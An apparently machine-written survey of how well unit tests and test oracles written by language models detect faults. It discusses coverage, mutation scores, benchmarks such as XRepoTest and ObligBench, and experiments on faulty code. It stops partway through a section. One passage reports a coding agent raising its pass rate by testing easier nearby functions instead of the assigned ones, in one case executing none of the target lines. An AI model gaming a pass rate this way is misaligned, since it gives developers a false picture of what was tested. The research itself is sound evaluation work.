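# Quality trends in unit tests and test oracles written by language models

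## Tests, oracles and the ways of measuring their quality

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of other code, often a single function, on chosen inputs and checks the result. Programmers keep unit tests next to the code and rerun them after each change to check whether the change broke anything. Writing tests by hand is slow, and researchers worked on generating them automatically long before language models existed. Language models now do much of this work. A coding agent (a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps) often writes both a program and its tests.

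The quality of generated tests is hard to judge because a test can run without error and still check nothing. It can also check for the wrong behaviour, with a fault in the program recorded as the intended result. Researchers have names for these problems and several scores to measure them, most of which are older than language models.

### The parts of a test

A unit test passes a chosen input to the code and includes an assertion, which compares the actual result with an expected one and fails the test if they differ. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) calls a test without its assertions the test prefix. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right or wrong. In a unit test, it usually consists of one or more assertions.

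A fault in Apache Commons Lang, a library of helper functions for the programming language Java, shows how much depends on the assertion. The library's method `StringUtils.equals` takes two pieces of text and returns true if they hold the same characters. It accepts any text of the general type `CharSequence`, which includes `String`, whose text never changes after creation, and `StringBuilder`, whose text a program can still edit.

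Until January 2012, the method returned true if both arguments were the same object. Otherwise, it returned false if either was missing (`null`, in Java) and compared all other pairs with the first argument's built-in comparison, `cs1.equals(cs2)`. A `String` counts as equal only to another `String`, so the method returned false for "abc" and a `StringBuilder` holding "abc". According to Java's documentation, which Apache Commons developers quote in a related bug report, the result of comparing two `CharSequence` objects this way is generally undefined. *Revision 1234915* (mbenson, 2012) corrected the method and changed the tests in the same commit. The corrected method keeps the built-in comparison for two `String`s and compares all other pairs character by character.

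Defects4J, a collection of real faults from open-source Java projects that stores a faulty and a corrected version for each, lists this one as Lang-14. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, gave both versions to the same language model with the same prompt template and asked for unit tests. The model wrote these two checks:

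```java
// after reading the corrected version
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// after reading the faulty version
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The input and the call are identical in both cases. The model found the one kind of input that triggers the fault, but in the second case it wrote the wrong expected value.

### The oracle problem

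Computers are fairly good at choosing test inputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues based on 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, describes nearly four decades of research on generating inputs that are likely to expose faults. This research doesn't establish what the program should return for those inputs. The oracle problem is the challenge of telling the desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Without a specification or other automatic check, a person has to judge each output, which Barr and colleagues see as a serious bottleneck for automated testing.

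The survey also gives a way to state exactly how an oracle can go wrong. Let *a* stand for an input together with the observed result. Let *D(a)* mean that the oracle accepts it, and *G(a)* that it really is correct, according to an imagined "ground truth" oracle that always has the right answer (and that nobody possesses outside trivial cases). Then

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: whatever the oracle accepts is correct;
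- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: whatever is correct, the oracle accepts.

For the single input in the example, the `assertTrue` check is both sound and complete. The `assertFalse` check is neither, since it accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. A test with no assertion accepts any answer, so it is complete but cannot detect a wrong answer.

### Expected values from the code and from a specification

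According to Bodicoat and colleagues, older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop typically rely on regression oracles, which use the code's current output as the expected value, on the assumption that the current version is correct.

Where the assumption holds, this is sensible. A regression oracle taken from the corrected `equals` expects true for "abc" and the `StringBuilder`. If a programmer later simplifies the method back to `cs1.equals(cs2)`, the test fails and exposes the old fault. An oracle taken from the faulty method expects false, so its test passes until somebody corrects the fault. The test then fails, and a developer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

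The alternative is to take the expected value from a specification, meaning any description of what the code should do, from a formal condition to a sentence in the documentation. For example, the Apache Commons documentation in place by April 2014 describes `equals` as returning true if its two arguments represent equal sequences of characters. "abc" and a `StringBuilder` holding "abc" represent equal sequences, so the expected value is true whatever the code returns.

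A specification alone doesn't guarantee that tests will catch the fault, though. The documentation lists five worked examples below that sentence, all using only `String`s and `null`. A tester or model that turned only these examples into assertions would get five correct tests, but all five would also pass on the faulty method. Catching Lang-14 requires reading the general sentence and thinking of a type of text that the examples leave out.

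A reader also cannot tell from an assertion where its expected value came from. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies of oracles that language models write or act as, and sorts them by what would justify a verdict. It distinguishes seven sources of justification, including the current implementation, a specification, an earlier version of the program, a person's judgment, and the model's own knowledge from training. In just over half of the studies, the oracle reaches a verdict without a specification.

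The last source on that list matters for Lang-14 because `StringUtils.equals` is public code, and a model's training data may well have included both the method and its tests. Zhao and colleagues cannot rule this out for Defects4J in general, but they observe large differences between the tests that models write for the faulty and corrected versions of the same method. This suggests that the code in the prompt influences the tests more than memorization does.

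### Coverage

The oldest and cheapest score ignores the oracle altogether. Coverage is the share of the code that a set of tests executes:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{lines (or branches) that the tests execute}}{\text{all lines (or branches)}}$$

A branch is one of the ways a decision in the code can go, so each `if` contributes two. The following test for `equals` has four calls and no assertion:

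```java
String s = "abc";
StringUtils.equals(s, s);                        // same object
StringUtils.equals(s, null);                     // one text missing
StringUtils.equals(s, "abd");                    // two different Strings
StringUtils.equals(s, new StringBuilder("abc")); // the pair behind Lang-14
```

The corrected method contains three `if` statements, which give it six branches. The four calls take all six branches and execute every line, so coverage is 100%. Coverage is also 100% on the faulty method, which has two `if` statements and four branches. The test runs the faulty line on the input that produces the wrong result, but it passes because it discards the result.

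Run alone, the model's `assertTrue` check covers three of the six branches in the corrected method and two of the four in the faulty one. Its branch coverage is 50% in both versions, and it finds the fault.

Tests without assertions are an extreme case of what coverage misses. PIT's *Real world mutation testing*, the home page of a testing tool for Java, uses them as its example and adds that they are uncommon in most code bases. Much more often, tests execute code but check only part of what it does. Low coverage is still informative, because a test cannot find a fault in a line it never runs.

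Zhao and colleagues also measure a stricter form of coverage, modified condition coverage, which requires each part of a compound condition to affect the outcome by itself. The four calls above don't meet this requirement because the first argument is never `null`, but a few more calls would meet it, still without any assertions.

### Mutants, mutation score and validity rate

To find out whether tests detect faults, one can plant some. A mutant is a copy of the program with one deliberate fault. A test kills the mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the copy, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the whole set of tests kills:

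$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

A second number goes with it when a model writes the tests. The validity rate is the share of generated tests that pass on a reference implementation, a version of the program that the researchers take as correct:

$$\text{validity rate} = \frac{\text{generated tests that pass on the reference}}{\text{all generated tests}}$$

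Suppose a model has written four tests for `equals`, and the corrected method is the reference. Test 1 asserts that a text equals itself, test 2 that "abc" and `null` differ, and test 3 that "abc" and "abd" differ. Test 4, the mistaken one from Lang-14, asserts that "abc" and a `StringBuilder` holding "abc" differ. The table shows the result of each test on five mutants of the corrected method.

| Version of the method | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
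|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (corrected method) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Mutant A: returns false for the same object | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Mutant B: returns true when one text is missing | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Mutant C: returns true for any two `String`s | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Mutant D: returns false for all other pairs | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Mutant E: ignores upper and lower case for all other pairs | pass | pass | pass | fail |

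Three of the four tests pass on the reference, so the validity rate is 75%. Those three tests kill three of the five mutants (A, B and C), so the mutation score is 60%.

Test 4 is the only test that fails on mutant E. If every failure counted as a kill, the suite would be credited with four of the five mutants, a score of 80%. But test 4 fails on the correct program in the same way, so its failure on E has nothing to do with the planted fault. By this method, a test that always fails would be counted as killing every mutant and would score 100%. For this reason, *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) removes all tests that fail on the reference before counting kills. It also runs each suite three times on the reference and drops any test whose result changes between runs, since a test that fails at random would be credited with kills at random.

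If test 4 is replaced with its correct opposite, which asserts that the two texts are equal, the new test passes on the reference, kills mutant D and raises the filtered score to 4/5. Without the filter, the score with the wrong test was also 4/5, so it would not have distinguished the right test from the wrong one. Mutant D reproduces the Lang-14 fault, at least for this pair of inputs, and the wrong test passes on it.

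The meaning of a published mutation score depends on its denominator. Zhao and colleagues report a raw score, which divides the number of killed mutants by all mutants of the method, and a normalised score, which divides it by only the mutants in code that the tests execute. Tests 1 to 3 never reach the comparison that mutants D and E alter, so their raw score is 3/5 and their normalised score is 3/3. A suite can therefore have a normalised score of 100% without executing the whole method.

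Some mutants are not faults, because they behave the same as the original program for every input. No test can kill these mutants, which are called equivalent. For example, a mutant of `equals` that sends two `String`s through the general character-by-character comparison still returns the same answers as the original. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so researchers work around them. Egashira and colleagues keep a mutant only if a test in their reference suite kills it, which guarantees that a perfect score is possible.

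Planted faults are also small and artificial, and researchers have long disagreed about how well they represent real ones. Zhao and colleagues find both scores useful for comparing models, but only when the code the models read is correct.

### Four outcomes on faulty and corrected code

When a real fault and its correction are available, researchers can run each generated test on both the faulty and the corrected version instead of using mutants. The names used here for the four possible results come from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026), a study that injected faults into real projects. The examples in the table are for Lang-14.

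| | Passes on the corrected code | Fails on the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty code | Fault-revealing: asserts that "abc" and a `StringBuilder` holding "abc" are equal | Invalid: asserts that "abc" and "ABC" are equal |
| Passes on the faulty code | Weak: calls the method on every branch and checks nothing | Fault-enforcing: asserts that "abc" and a `StringBuilder` holding "abc" differ |

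The names describe a test in relation to one fault, so a test that is weak for one fault may be a good test for another. Test 1 above, which asserts that a text equals itself, is weak with respect to Lang-14 but kills mutant A.

The validity rate depends only on a test's column in this table, not its row. Fault-revealing and weak tests both count as valid, so a suite of only weak tests has a validity rate of 100%. Zhao and colleagues measure detection directly by reporting the share of faulty methods whose suite contains at least one fault-revealing test.

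A developer who has only the faulty code cannot tell a fault-revealing test from an invalid one, because both fail. According to Charoosaei and colleagues, test generators based on language models repair or discard failing tests on the assumption that the code is right. If the code is wrong, the generators lose the fault-revealing tests and keep the fault-enforcing ones. Mutation scoring has the same problem when the reference code is faulty, because it first filters out tests that fail on that code. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues do not compute mutation scores for tests written from faulty code.

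A reference version can itself contain bugs, as the later history of `equals` shows. Version 3.4 of the library still used the comparison that had fixed Lang-14. Apache Commons' bug report *StringUtils#equals fails with Index OOBE on non-Strings with identical leading prefix* describes how the method in that version crashed when comparing "foo" with "foobar" if neither was a `String`, although it should have returned false. The developers fixed this in version 3.5. A benchmark that used version 3.4 as its reference would have marked a correct test for that pair as invalid.

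Scores for writing code also depend on tests, but the model does not write them. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a model reads a bug report or feature request along with the project's code and writes a change. The evaluators then apply the change and run tests that the model has not seen. The change succeeds only if every test passes, both those that fail before the correct fix and pass after it and those that check that existing functions still work. Tests of the first kind, which benchmarks call fail-to-pass, are fault-revealing tests. The projects' developers write these tests, so a SWE-bench score does not measure whether the model could have written them.

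## Coverage and mutation scores in test-writing benchmarks

In a test-writing benchmark, researchers give a model existing code, ask it to write tests and run them. Most of these benchmarks treat the supplied code as correct, so a test that fails on it counts as bad. Researchers then compute a coverage score for the passing tests and, less often, a mutation score. Both scores are easy to compute because neither requires a real fault, but they don't show whether high-scoring tests would find real faults.

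### TestGenEval and the class-level study

TestGenEval (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2025) pairs Python code files with their test files, and a model has to write a whole test file or complete part of one. Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) report in *XREPOTEST* that TestGenEval has 1,210 tasks and that the model sees the file under test but not the rest of the project. Zhao and colleagues count ten models in its original evaluation, which reported mutation scores as well as coverage. Only five of the 16 evaluation studies on their list reported both.

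*Prompt Engineering in LLMs for Automated Unit Test Generation* (Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues, 2024) examines 216,300 tests that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B wrote for 690 Java classes. Testing a whole class often requires building objects and calling several methods in the right order. Some of the classes came from projects released after May 2023, which made it less likely that the models had seen them in training.

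In the study by Ouédraogo and colleagues, the main obstacle was getting the tests to run. Models referred to methods and classes that did not exist, and in the worst configurations 86% of the tests failed to compile. Prompting the model to work through several lines of reasoning before writing anything reduced these errors, though many remained. The measures they list are mostly about form (compilation, readability, coverage, poor test design), so the study provides little evidence of whether the tests find faults.

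### XRepoTest

Le Quang and colleagues published the XRepoTest benchmark in August 2026. It covers 3,642 functions from open-source projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. They insert each generated test suite into the project and run it with the project's own build system and dependencies. They tested 14 models, from the small Qwen3 (8B) to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the standard setting, they give the model only the function and the signature of its class.

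A suite passes only if every test in it passes, and even the best models write mostly failing suites. Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the highest pass rate in any language, 26.93% in PHP, and also the highest in Rust, 12.78%.

For Go, Rust and Ruby there are also two versions of the mutation score. The first averages over all functions and gives a function zero if its suite fails or it has no mutation result. The second, in brackets in the table, averages only over functions with a passing suite and a mutation result. The table shows six of the 14 models, with all figures in per cent.

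| Model | Go | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.62 (76.96) | 6.29 (78.68) | 4.14 (75.62) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18.87 (82.24) | 0.55 (93.25) | 3.26 (61.88) |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 15.04 (78.63) | 1.25 (84.44) | 2.72 (79.00) |
| DeepSeek V4-pro | 11.42 (83.96) | 1.67 (94.13) | 2.75 (73.22) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.86 (77.93) | 0.14 (93.59) | 1.04 (87.70) |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.39 (92.08) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |

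The first version of the score averages 3.2% over all models and the three languages, mostly because few suites run rather than because the assertions are weak. When GPT-5.2's Go suites pass, they kill about three quarters of the mutants. Le Quang and colleagues also conclude that the bottleneck is getting tests to execute.

In Rust and Ruby, missing data lower the first score further. Dividing GPT-5.2's first score by its second gives the share of functions with a mutation result, which is about 25% in Go, 5% in Rust and 8% in Ruby. Its suites pass for 26%, 12% and 26% of the functions, so almost every passing suite has a mutation result in Go, but fewer than half do in Rust and fewer than a third in Ruby. The benchmark's developers warn that the Ruby scores are lower bounds because their mutation tool works poorly with the language.

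The scores in brackets have a different weakness, because they count only the functions for which a model's suite passes, and those functions differ between models. Qwen3 (8B) has the highest such score for Go, 92.08%, but its suites pass for only three of the 706 Go functions (0.42%). Neither version of the score cleanly measures how well a model writes assertions.

More context raises pass rates. GPT-5.2's rate in Go rose from 25.78% to 37.68% when it was given the whole file instead of the function alone. Le Quang and colleagues also tested a coding agent, Claude Code, which could read the project, run its tests and repair them. On a smaller sample of functions, the agent's pass rate in Go was 98.4%, compared with 42.6% for the same underlying model answering once. The low pass rates in the standard setting are therefore a poor guide to how models perform as agents.

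The agent's results also show how a pass rate can mislead. In PHP, the agent raised its pass rate from 48.3% to 59.8%, while coverage of the assigned functions fell from 50.4% to 17.1%. The share of suites that called the assigned function directly dropped from 98.9% to 27.6%, because many of the agent's tests called easier functions nearby. In one Julia task, the assigned function was a version of `iterate` that walks backwards through a queue. The agent's test called `iterate` on an ordinary queue, so Julia ran the forward version. The test passed without executing any of the 13 lines it was supposed to check.

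### Successive generations of models

To measure whether tests are improving, researchers would have to run the same benchmark with the same prompts on successive generations of models. Ouédraogo et al. and Le Quang et al. each report results for a single batch of models, so neither study shows a trend. Their results can't be combined to show one either, because the studies differ in languages, tasks and rules for failing suites.

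The closest available evidence of a trend comes from XRepoTest, which tested DeepSeek V3.2 and its successor, V4-pro, with the same set-up. The mutation score for Go rose from 3.86% with V3.2 to 11.42% with V4-pro. Most of the gain came from more suites passing, as the pass rate rose from 5.24% to 13.88%. The mutation score on passing suites rose only from 77.93% to 83.96%.

In Rust, the score on passing suites fell from 87.70% to 73.22%, but these figures are based on about 11 and 35 functions. The older model's score in Ruby is based on a single function. The comparison is decent evidence that the newer model writes more tests that work. The data are too thin to show whether its assertions are any stronger, and the newer model may also be attempting harder functions.

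Le Quang and colleagues also compared the test-writing results of 12 of their models with the same models' results on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation with pass rate was 0.44, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. They call the link strong in the main text but moderate in the appendix, which fits the number better. With only 12 models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. The comparison covers pass rates, compilation, coverage and direct calls to the assigned function, but not mutation scores.

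### What ObligBench adds

A single percentage for coverage or mutants killed doesn't show what the tests left out. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (October 2026), Shi, Luo and colleagues addressed this with ObligBench, a benchmark of 895 complex and 700 simple Java functions. For each function, they list what a test should check and score each kind of check separately.

GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini-3.6-flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B generated a total of 14,320 test files for the complex functions under four prompting strategies. This is again a single batch of models. About 72% of the files could be scored. The rest failed to compile, failed when run, or contained only a placeholder. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate, 13.4%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B had by far the highest, 65.3%.

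In 623 files, or 4.4% of the total, an assertion expected a different value from the one the function returned. Shi and colleagues class these assertions as wrong oracles, assuming that the function is correct. They took the functions from a large collection of public code, so in a few cases the assertion could be right and the function faulty.

#### Unusual inputs

The first set of scores measures whether the tests try the inputs they should, such as both values of a true-or-false parameter, zero and a negative number for a numeric one, and `null` for an object. The models tried both truth values about 93% of the time. They tried `null` in only 34.8% of the places where the parameter's type allowed it, empty strings or collections in 38.8%, and negative numbers in 23.8%.

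Branch coverage can be perfect in spite of such gaps. Consider this condition:

```java
if (text == null || text.isEmpty())
```

One test with an empty string and one with a non-empty string cover both branches of the `if`. Coverage is then 100%, but neither test passes `null`, so they would miss a fault in how the code handles it.

The percentages may be too low. The scoring program could not work out the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests, so it may have missed some inputs that the tests did try. It also requires a `null` for every parameter that could hold one, whether or not the function is meant to accept it. Still, the pattern is similar across models, and tests of the simple functions were also weak on negative and empty inputs.

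GPT-5.4 tried `null` in 33% of the relevant places when asked for tests straight away, and in 66% when it first had to write a plan. At least part of the gap therefore comes from the model's default behavior.

#### Paths that handle errors

The second set of scores concerns branches and error handling. Shi and colleagues make two mutants of each `if`, one with the condition always true and one with it always false. A test file gets full credit for killing both and half credit for killing one. They also delete the contents of each `catch` block, which runs when an error occurs, and check whether any test fails. They do the same for the `default` part of a `switch`, which handles any value not listed in the cases.

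They then compare their results with those of PIT, a mutation tool for Java. The table's second column gives the share of each kind of construct for which PIT produced a mutant.

| Construct | Share with a PIT mutant | PIT score | ObligBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `catch` block | 0.453 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| `default` group | 0.447 | 0.449 | 0.312 |
| `case` group | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.440 |
| `if` | 0.930 | 0.927 | 0.448 |
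| `else if` | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.519 |
| Ternary (an `if` inside an expression) | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.520 |
| Explicit `throw` | 0.014 | – | 0.475 |

The last row shows the clearest gap in what the mutation score measures. PIT, as configured here, almost never alters a statement that deliberately raises an error, so a suite could leave these statements untested and lose hardly anything on its mutation score.

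For the three kinds of condition, Shi and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two score columns to the half-credit rule, because PIT's score gives full credit for any kill. In all six rows with a PIT score, that score is also within 0.01 of the share in the column before it. Two separate quantities are unlikely to agree so closely, so the PIT scores may mainly reflect how many constructs PIT can alter.

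The low score for `catch` blocks doesn't depend on this comparison. Some of these mutants may be impossible to kill, for example if the block only writes to a log. But a score of 0.100 across 3,257 items suggests that the tests rarely check how the code handles exceptions.

#### Assertions

The third set of scores measures the strength of the assertions, and the models do better on it. Shi and colleagues change a function's return value and count a kill only if an assertion catches the change. Ordinary mutation scores also count a kill when the mutant makes the test crash, which requires no assertion. Even by this stricter rule, the tests caught 84.2% of the changed return values that they reached.

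The tests were weaker on errors and on the contents of objects. When the function raised a different type of error from the original, the tests detected the change in 62.5% of cases, partly because some of them accepted any error. When it returned an object of the right type with default values inside, they detected the change in only 53 of 163 cases. A test that only checks that the result isn't `null` will accept such an object.

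ObligBench contains no real faults, so it cannot measure how many faults tests miss because of these gaps. It is mainly useful for showing where tests can have gaps despite a good overall score.

### Whether the scores predict detection of real faults

Mughal and Bilal found that only 35 of the 83 oracle studies in their review evaluate fault detection. Only 20 use mutation analysis in any role, and 13 use it to check whether the oracle catches planted faults. Many more studies, 52, compare the generated oracle with a known one.

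Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 178 publications available by the end of July 2026 in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*. They conclude that providing more context and repairing failing tests help make tests executable, but that the effects on oracle correctness and fault detection vary between studies. Direct measurements of fault detection are scarce, though this matters less if coverage and mutation scores are good proxies for it.

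Zhao and colleagues tested this on 318 faulty methods from 17 Java projects in Defects4J. They asked 11 models to write tests for each method, once from the faulty version and once from the corrected one. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so there were 13 configurations, which generated 101,123 tests in total.

#### When the supplied code is correct

The models wrote the first group of tests from the corrected versions. This setup imitates regression testing, in which a later change breaks correct code. A suite detects the fault if it contains at least one fault-revealing test.

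Zhao and colleagues computed one average score and one detection rate for each configuration and correlated the two. They repeated the calculation with equal-sized suites, keeping 3, 5 or 10 randomly chosen tests per method.

| Average score of a configuration | All tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.617 | 0.205 | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| Branch coverage | 0.861 | 0.679 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
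| Modified condition coverage | 0.573 | 0.098 | 0.554 | 0.587 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.863 | 0.702 | 0.695 | 0.833 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.493 | 0.354 | 0.386 | 0.532 |

Models whose tests cover more branches, or kill a larger share of all mutants (the raw mutation score), also tend to detect more real faults. Branch coverage is as good an indicator of fault detection as the raw mutation score, although it ignores assertions and takes far less computation.

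The normalised mutation score does worse, and its correlation is not statistically significant when all tests are included. This makes sense because a suite can get a high normalised score while leaving much of the method, and any faults there, untested.

With only thirteen points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.861 is wide, from about 0.59 to 0.96 by the usual formula. The points are not fully independent, since two models appear twice. The correlation also depends on how the results are averaged. Pooling the branches of all methods before dividing, which gives long methods more weight, lowers it to 0.542 for branch coverage and 0.622 for the raw mutation score.

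The corrected code may also make the task easier than it would be in practice. The fix often adds a branch for the exact case that used to fail, so a model that tries to cover every branch is led to the input that exposes the old fault. Developers who write tests to protect correct code from future faults don't have this hint.

Within a single model, the link between these scores and detection rates largely disappears. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 methods with their test suites and checked whether groups with higher scores also had higher detection rates. The correlations for coverage were typically below 0.2, and those for mutation scores were also weak in every model.

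A plausible reason is that a better model tests all methods more thoroughly, which raises both its coverage and its detection rate. Two groups of suites from the same model differ mainly in which methods they contain. Detecting a given fault depends on having one particular input with a proper check, and the overall share of branches covered is a weak indicator of whether a suite has that.

So the scores are useful for choosing between models, but much less useful for telling whether a developer's chosen model writes better tests for one part of a project than for another.

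#### When the supplied code is faulty

However, when the models write their tests from the faulty version and have to expose the fault already there, coverage correlates only weakly with detection, even across models. Zhao and colleagues don't give the individual coefficients for this case, but they report the same pattern in every setting.

A suite with higher coverage is more likely to contain an input on which the faulty and corrected versions behave differently. Such an input is enough to detect the fault if the model copies its expected values from correct code, but if it copies them from faulty code, as in the Lang-14 example, the test checks for the wrong value even though coverage can be just as high.

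Tests can fully cover faulty code without exposing the fault, especially when the fault is an omission. Faulty code often lacks a branch it should have, and no test can cover a branch that doesn't exist. Full coverage of the faulty version therefore doesn't require the input that would expose the fault.

Mutation testing cannot measure whether a suite detects a fault already present in the supplied code, because it first discards every test that fails on that code, including those that expose the fault. The score therefore covers only tests that missed the fault, and a suite can score highly by confirming the faulty behaviour in detail.

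#### Earlier findings on tests written by people

Software researchers had grown sceptical of coverage and mutation scores before language models wrote tests. Zhao and colleagues designed their experiment to replicate two older studies that had questioned these scores. In 2014, Inozemtseva and colleagues found that the link between coverage and mutation scores largely disappeared when they compared test suites of equal size. Papadakis and colleagues found much the same for the link between mutation scores and real faults. Both studies mainly used tests written by people, though Papadakis and colleagues included some from the search-based tool EvoSuite.

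The older objection was that large suites score better on everything. Both teams built their suites by drawing tests at random from a pool for the whole project. Each additional test could cover more code, kill more mutants and detect more faults, so all three measures rose with suite size even if nothing else connected them. In the suites that language models write for a single method, size has almost no correlation with the raw mutation score (0.031 when all models are pooled). Zhao and colleagues suggest that models write more tests for methods that need more, so a longer suite is not more thorough.

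The new study presents its results as a substantial departure from the older work. This is true of its comparison between models, but the older studies didn't compare test writers in this way. The new study also finds weak correlations among suites from a single model, which is its closest match to the older work. The two sets of findings are compatible if coverage and mutation scores reflect how thorough a test writer is in general but are poor indicators of a particular suite's worth.

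### Three kinds of tool on GitBug Java

The measures can also give conflicting results when researchers compare language models with older methods. In *Test Wars*, Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella (2025) ran three tools on 136 faults from GitBug Java, a collection of faults that developers fixed in 2023. EvoSuite searches for tests by varying them and keeping those that increase coverage. Kex uses symbolic execution, which analyses the conditions in the code to work out which inputs lead down each path. TestSpark sends the class to a language model with a request for 100% line coverage.

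Abdullin and colleagues tried TestSpark with four language models and kept ChatGPT-4o, mainly because the others could not handle large classes. With ChatGPT-4, for example, 1,229 of 1,360 runs failed because the prompt was too long. An apparent jump between two model generations may therefore have nothing to do with how well they write tests.

Each tool ran ten times on the faulty version of each class. The coverage figures are averages.

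| Tool | Tests that compile | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Faults reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 97.30% | 46.44% | 34.91% | 8 of 136 |
| Kex | 99.99% | 38.60% | 24.72% | 10 of 136 |
| TestSpark with ChatGPT-4o | 57.97% | 38.13% | 24.63% | 0 of 136 |

EvoSuite achieves the highest coverage in the comparison by Abdullin and colleagues. It also has the highest mean mutation score, 30.56%, but the language model has the highest median, 6.32%, and wins the most class-by-class comparisons. Abdullin and colleagues interpret these wins as a sign that the model understands the intended behaviour better and writes better oracles. However, the model reproduced no faults, while Kex, which had the worst mutation scores, reproduced the most.

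This fits what Zhao and colleagues found for faulty input, where good scores do not predict fault detection. However, the comparison is complicated by how Abdullin and colleagues counted faults. They treated a fault as reproduced if the test results differed between the faulty and the corrected version, which is true of both fault-revealing and fault-enforcing tests. EvoSuite typically relies on regression oracles, and the code in this experiment was faulty, so some of the eight faults it reproduced may be cases where it recorded the wrong behaviour as correct.

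This cannot explain the language model's result of zero, because none of its tests changed from failing to passing, or the reverse, after a correction. That may be partly because two fifths of its tests did not compile.

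## Experiments in which the code given to the model is faulty

Researchers can measure fault detection directly if they know where the fault is. They either insert a fault into correct code or take a real one, along with its fix, from a project's history. They then give a model only the faulty version, ask it to write tests, and sort the tests into the four categories introduced earlier.

In practice, models are often given faulty code, because developers who ask for tests of new code rarely know whether it is faulty, and most tools include the code in the prompt. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) covers 20 approaches to writing oracles with language models. Of these, 75% include the program under test in the prompt, 30% include a specification and 20% include documentation.

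### Planted faults in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

Charoosaei and colleagues planted faults in 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and merge. The requests came from the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They made 60,780 mutants of the code around each change and then filtered them twice.

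First, they dropped every mutant that the project's own tests caught, since maintainers would not normally merge a change that fails the tests. Of the mutants they could run on, the tests caught 58.6% in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and only 16.0% in pandas. Second, they showed a model the correct and mutated functions together and gave it eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. They kept a mutant only if the model succeeded, which removes equivalent mutants.

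Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote a regression test for each remaining fault. It received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that covered the changed lines and passed on the faulty code, and it received the result of each attempt.

| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
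|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

Enforcing tests outnumber revealing ones by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5, depending on the project. The exact shares are uncertain because a few pull requests contribute many of the enforcing tests (for SciPy, the 95% interval is 8.4% to 26.2%). The problem is still widespread, since at least one planted fault led to an enforcing test in 92 of the 145 pull requests.

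One of these tests comes from SciPy's pull request 20284. The correct code checks whether the caller has left out the optional optimizer setting. The planted fault inverts this check, so an ordinary call without an optimizer raises an error. The model wrote a test asserting that this call raises an error.

Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests expect an error in this way, compared with 3% to 9% of the revealing tests. Excluding all such tests narrows the gap in SciPy and pandas, but enforcing tests still outnumber revealing ones by 2.6 to 4.3 times.

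#### The effect of the acceptance rule

The low share of revealing tests is partly due to the acceptance rule. As is usual for test generators, the model keeps revising a test until it passes on the code it was given. The table includes revealing tests only because the researchers also kept tests that still failed after the sixth turn. Nobody knows how many correct tests the model wrote in an early turn and then changed to match the fault.

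The share of enforcing tests among those that pass on the faulty code is more relevant to a developer who uses such a generator. Calculated from the study's counts, this share is 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

The failing tests included six to eight invalid tests for every test that revealed a fault, so a developer who kept them and investigated every failure would mostly find mistakes in the tests.

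All the faults had escaped the developers' tests, which makes them harder to find than an average fault. But the set also included only faults that a model had detected when it saw the correct version of the code, which makes them easier to find. When the researchers reviewed the fault-revealing tests by hand, they found that many concerned obvious and unrealistic mutations, so the detection rate for real faults may be even lower.

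The experiment also used only one small model. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that larger models, which follow instructions better, might enforce faults even more often, but they didn't test this.

#### Whether enforcing tests last

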